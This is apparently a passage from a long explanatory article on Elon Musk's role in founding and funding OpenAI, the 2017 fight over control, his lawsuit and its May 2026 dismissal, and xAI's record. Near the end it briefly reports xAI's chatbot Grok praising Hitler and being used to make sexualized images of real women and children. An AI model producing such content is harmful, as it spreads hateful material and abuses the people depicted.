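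The quarrel cannot be the whole explanation. Metz and colleagues of The New York Times place it at Musk's birthday party that July, but Altman had already emailed Musk in May to suggest a laboratory that might reach advanced AI before Google. Both men already distrusted Google. Musk testified that the company then had all the money, computers and talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He had also just heard DeepMind's plans at the safety meeting at SpaceX.

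The founders thought an open nonprofit would be safer because it would have no shareholders pressing for profit, and because sharing the technology would keep any one person or company from dominating everyone else. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that the best defense against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Wide access might protect people from a monopolist but not from a machine that nobody can control, and sharing the design of such a machine would let more people build it.

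Musk was less committed to a nonprofit structure and to open research than his testimony suggests. Three weeks before OpenAI's launch, he wrote to Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. Soon afterward, he replied "Yup" when Sutskever told him that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

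### A $1 billion pledge and $133 million in donations

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". OpenAI announced that figure in December 2015 and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

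According to TechStory, the donors named at OpenAI's launch were Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit connected with Y Combinator. YC Research never paid anything. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and later forgave the loan.

OpenAI received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, or 13 percent of the announced sum, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). Open Philanthropy, which was not among the original donors, gave almost as much as Musk.

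| Donor | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | About $38 million | 2016–2020 |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million | Three years from 2017 |
| All others | About $65 million | 2016–2020 |
| Total received | $133.2 million | 2016–2020 |
| Total announced | $1 billion | December 2015 |

*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers published on FindLaw, gives the dates of Musk's gifts. He gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, first through YC.org, a charity that accepted gifts for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. He also paid $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. Subtracting the rent from his total leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly payments.

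Musk has given several figures for his contribution to OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote online that he had donated $100 million, and in 2025 his lawyer put the sum at about $45 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that under questioning in April 2026 he settled on $38 million "in strict monetary terms". He added that OpenAI would not exist without him. That claim is plausible, because he supplied most of the early money, helped recruit Sutskever, and could reach the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia by phone.

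Musk, a founder, already co-chaired OpenAI's board, but Open Philanthropy gained a board seat for Holden Karnofsky through its grant. It wanted some influence over how OpenAI handled safety. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Donations still fell well short in 2018, when OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to trial coverage in The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. The major donors that year included Hoffman's foundation, Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures, the video game executive Gabe Newell, Amazon's cloud business, and Alameda Research. The Good Ventures money was probably part of Open Philanthropy's grant.

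### The struggle for control in 2017

By 2017 OpenAI's researchers had concluded that progress depended on running very large experiments. In July Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips as soon as possible, and that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. That was ten times the original pledge, most of which donors had not paid.

OpenAI (2024) has published many of the emails and messages from the following months. OpenAI selected them as one side in a lawsuit, but several are in Musk's own words. On July 13, after meeting Musk, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. A month later, an OpenAI program beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that it was time for "the next step".

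That step was to form a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI says Musk asked for a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive, and told the others he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. On September 15, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders.

Musk proposed to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold one seat each. He expected the board to grow to about 16, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes. He later told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly. But under the terms he emailed, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new member, so any two of his four appointees could have blocked new directors and preserved his majority.

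Sutskever and Brockman almost accepted. On September 20 they wrote that the plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though he had told them he did not want it. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to stop Demis Hassabis of DeepMind from using AGI to become a dictator, so it made no sense to let Musk become one. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later, telling them to leave or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would give nothing more until they firmly committed to stay.

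Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman sent word that he wanted to continue with it. Musk's lawyers later obtained Brockman's private notes, which cast doubt on this. In September he had called the negotiations "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a company, and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

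In the most quoted note, Brockman wrote that if they promised to stay a nonprofit and became a company three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the text. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to specific terms, including two more board seats for him and a promise not to quit, and they never did. In context, Brockman seems to have been explaining why he should not make a promise he might break. This counts in his favor, but he still told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, without disclosing how strongly he himself preferred a company.

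### Musk leaves the board

Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts during the negotiations, and Hoffman helped pay salaries. At a meeting in November 2017, Musk complained that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash while other people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. He said Moskovitz had donated but "doesn't even show up personally". When the others told Musk they would eventually need $10 billion, he thought they could never raise it as a nonprofit.

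On January 31, 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI and pay for its research, but the team did not want to work there. He resigned from the board on February 20. OpenAI said publicly that his departure would avoid a conflict with Tesla's AI work, which was true but left out the fight over control.

Musk continued to pay OpenAI's rent after he left, spending almost $10 million. In August 2018 Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm, and in March 2019 a draft of the public announcement. The for-profit arm would cap investors' profits, and the nonprofit would stay in charge. Musk's only known request was that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new business. OpenAI then moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the for-profit arm. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence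 that Altman had told Musk about this transfer or the size of the cap.

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, about seven and a half times what donors gave it from 2016 to 2020. Musk had correctly argued that donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI needed, but his prediction that it would fail without Tesla was wrong.

### Did Musk's donations create a charitable trust?

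Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, and filed a broader suit in federal court on August 5. Most of its 26 claims were dropped or dismissed before trial, and the main remaining claim concerned what a donor can demand after giving the money.

Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that a donor who dislikes what a charity does later can usually only stop giving. A donor who can prove that the charity lied to get the money may have a claim for fraud. Another exception is a charitable trust, which exists when someone hands over property and makes clear that the recipient must use it for a particular charitable purpose.

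Gonzalez Rogers compared the case with a dispute at the University of California, Los Angeles. A foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery on the condition that the holder meet certain requirements. The foundation sued because it thought the university had not appointed a qualified person, and a California court held that it had the right to sue. If the foundation had given the money for the university's general purposes, there would have been no trust to enforce.

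Musk argued that he had given on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI replied that he had set no restrictions, and that its tax returns and audited accounts showed no restricted gifts. It also argued that the money was no longer Musk's when it arrived, because YC.org and the donor-advised funds had owned it and he had only advised them where to send it.

In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's plans to restructure, calling the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. At an earlier hearing she had asked why Musk gave tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported.

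Her January 2026 ruling allowed the case to go to trial. She held that Musk could sue even though his money had passed through other charities, because they had always sent it where he advised. If she had ruled the other way, many donors who give this way could not have enforced conditions on their gifts. She left the jury to decide whether Musk had set any conditions.

His case on this point looks weak. Musk had fixed how much of his FLI gift could be spent each year, so he knew how to attach terms to a donation. OpenAI's founding certificate committed it to open-sourcing technology only "when applicable", and Musk himself tried to set up a for-profit company in 2017. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) quotes him telling the jury that a for-profit arm was acceptable as long as it did not become "the main thing". That is a reasonable condition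 for a donor to want, but it is much vaguer than funding a professorship in surgery.

Some evidence also supported Musk. OpenAI's founding certificate ruled out private gain, yet Brockman's stake in the company was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial. In 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could become a closed business.

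### The verdict of May 18, 2026

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to about $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure.

The nine jurors took less than two hours and answered only the first question on their form, whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, counted from when he knew or should have known about it. He filed on August 5, 2024, so he needed to show that he had not known by August 5, 2021. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found that he had known by then.

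Musk's lawyers argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI dropped its limit on profits. OpenAI answered that he had known about the for-profit arm since 2019. The jury gave no reasons, but Musk had helped OpenAI's case by writing publicly in September 2020, eleven months before the cutoff, that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

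The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. No court has therefore decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI breached it. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the decision was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. The jury did not have to decide why Musk waited, so Savitt claimed more than the jury had found.

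Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he argued that the ruling would set a precedent for looting charities. The appeal will be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. Appeals to the Ninth Circuit often take more than a year. Even if Musk wins, he would probably get a new trial rather than the money.

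### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk was its best-known signatory. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks earlier and announced it in July. He later said he had not expected anyone to agree to a pause.

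Musk's safety argument for xAI was that an AI built to seek the truth would be curious about the universe and so would want to keep humanity around as an interesting part of it. Curiosity would be weak protection. People cage many animals they find interesting, and a curious machine might want to experiment on people or keep only a few of them.

His support for regulation is better evidence that he meant his warnings. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models, including xAI, to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But xAI later sued to block another California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. In July 2026 the state was asking the Ninth Circuit to uphold a judge's refusal to suspend that law, according to Law360's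 *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

At the trial Musk again warned that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only way to prevent this was to keep AI away from people trying to make money from it. When Savitt then asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it created "some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI. In September 2026 he supported Dario Amodei's call for companies to slow down.

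### xAI's safety record and its sale to SpaceX

xAI has not been more careful than the companies Musk criticizes. In February 2025 it published a draft plan for managing serious risks and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. That July its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on Musk's social network X. The company apologized, and a day after the posts it released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish. It issued one in August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had complained.

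FLI, which Musk had helped establish as a funder of safety research, graded seven AI companies that same July. It gave xAI a D, OpenAI a C and Anthropic a C+, the highest grade. Around the new year, X users used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women and children, and regulators in several countries began investigations. These failures were far less serious than the catastrophe Musk warns about, but xAI's failure to keep its chatbot from praising Hitler gives little reason to trust the company with a far more powerful system.

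Musk started xAI as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported that the company gave up this status by May 2024, a few months after he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk argued that the combined company could put solar-powered data centers in orbit. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public when the trial began.

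Through his control of SpaceX, Musk now has the power over an AI laboratory that Sutskever and Brockman refused to give him at OpenAI in 2017. They had objected that no structure should depend on one person's good intentions. Altman made the same argument at the trial, though OpenAI's board had found in 2023 that Altman himself was hard to remove.

### Was Musk consistent?

Musk's defenders can point out that he has described the same danger since 2014, before he had an AI company to promote. He declined shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm, supported a law that would have bound xAI, and asked the court to send any damages to a charity. He also responded to Google in 2015 and OpenAI in 2023 in the same way, concluding that the people in charge of AI were untrustworthy and that he should supply an alternative.

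One problem with this reasoning is that it could justify any number of new laboratories. Musk helped found OpenAI, which became a rival to DeepMind, and later founded xAI, which became a rival to OpenAI. He has been fairly consistent about the danger, but his proposed remedy has changed from a nonprofit to a part of Tesla to a company of his own.

OpenAI attributes Musk's conduct to competition. In 2017, while on OpenAI's board, he was already using the laboratory for his businesses. Its researchers spent time improving Tesla's driver-assistance software, and he hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy, to work at Tesla. In 2025 Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. The board refused, as *Musk Complicates OpenAI’s Plan* describes, but the offer made it harder for OpenAI to pay its nonprofit a low price for giving up some of its control.

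His companies have also fought OpenAI in other courts. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. According to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to steal anything. xAI appealed in July. A separate suit concerns Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. By September, Musk's company had settled with Apple but was still suing OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

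Rivalry explains the timing of these lawsuits well. Musk complained about OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft in 2020 but sued only after ChatGPT had succeeded and he had started a competitor. Rivalry does not explain why he paid for safety research in 2015, or why he supported SB 1047, unless he thought the bill would hurt OpenAI more than xAI.

There is weaker evidence for some people's view that Musk is an enemy of effective altruism. In August 2022 he recommended a book by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, as "a close match for my philosophy". When he launched xAI, he took on an adviser, Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had received money from Open Philanthropy. At the trial, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors with ties to the movement, testified about Altman's 2023 dismissal, which Musk's lawyers used to attack Altman's honesty.

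Musk's quarrels have mostly been with particular people and over politics. He insulted Moskovitz in 2024, after Moskovitz compared Tesla to the fraudulent energy company Enron. In 2025, while working for President Trump, he helped dismantle the US foreign aid agency, which paid for the kind of health programs in poor countries that effective altruists value most. In February 2026 he called the AI made by Anthropic, a company with many links to effective altruism, "misanthropic and evil", because he thought it was biased against white people, Asians and men. Thiel has urged him to drop the Giving Pledge, but unlike Thiel, Musk has supported slowing AI down.
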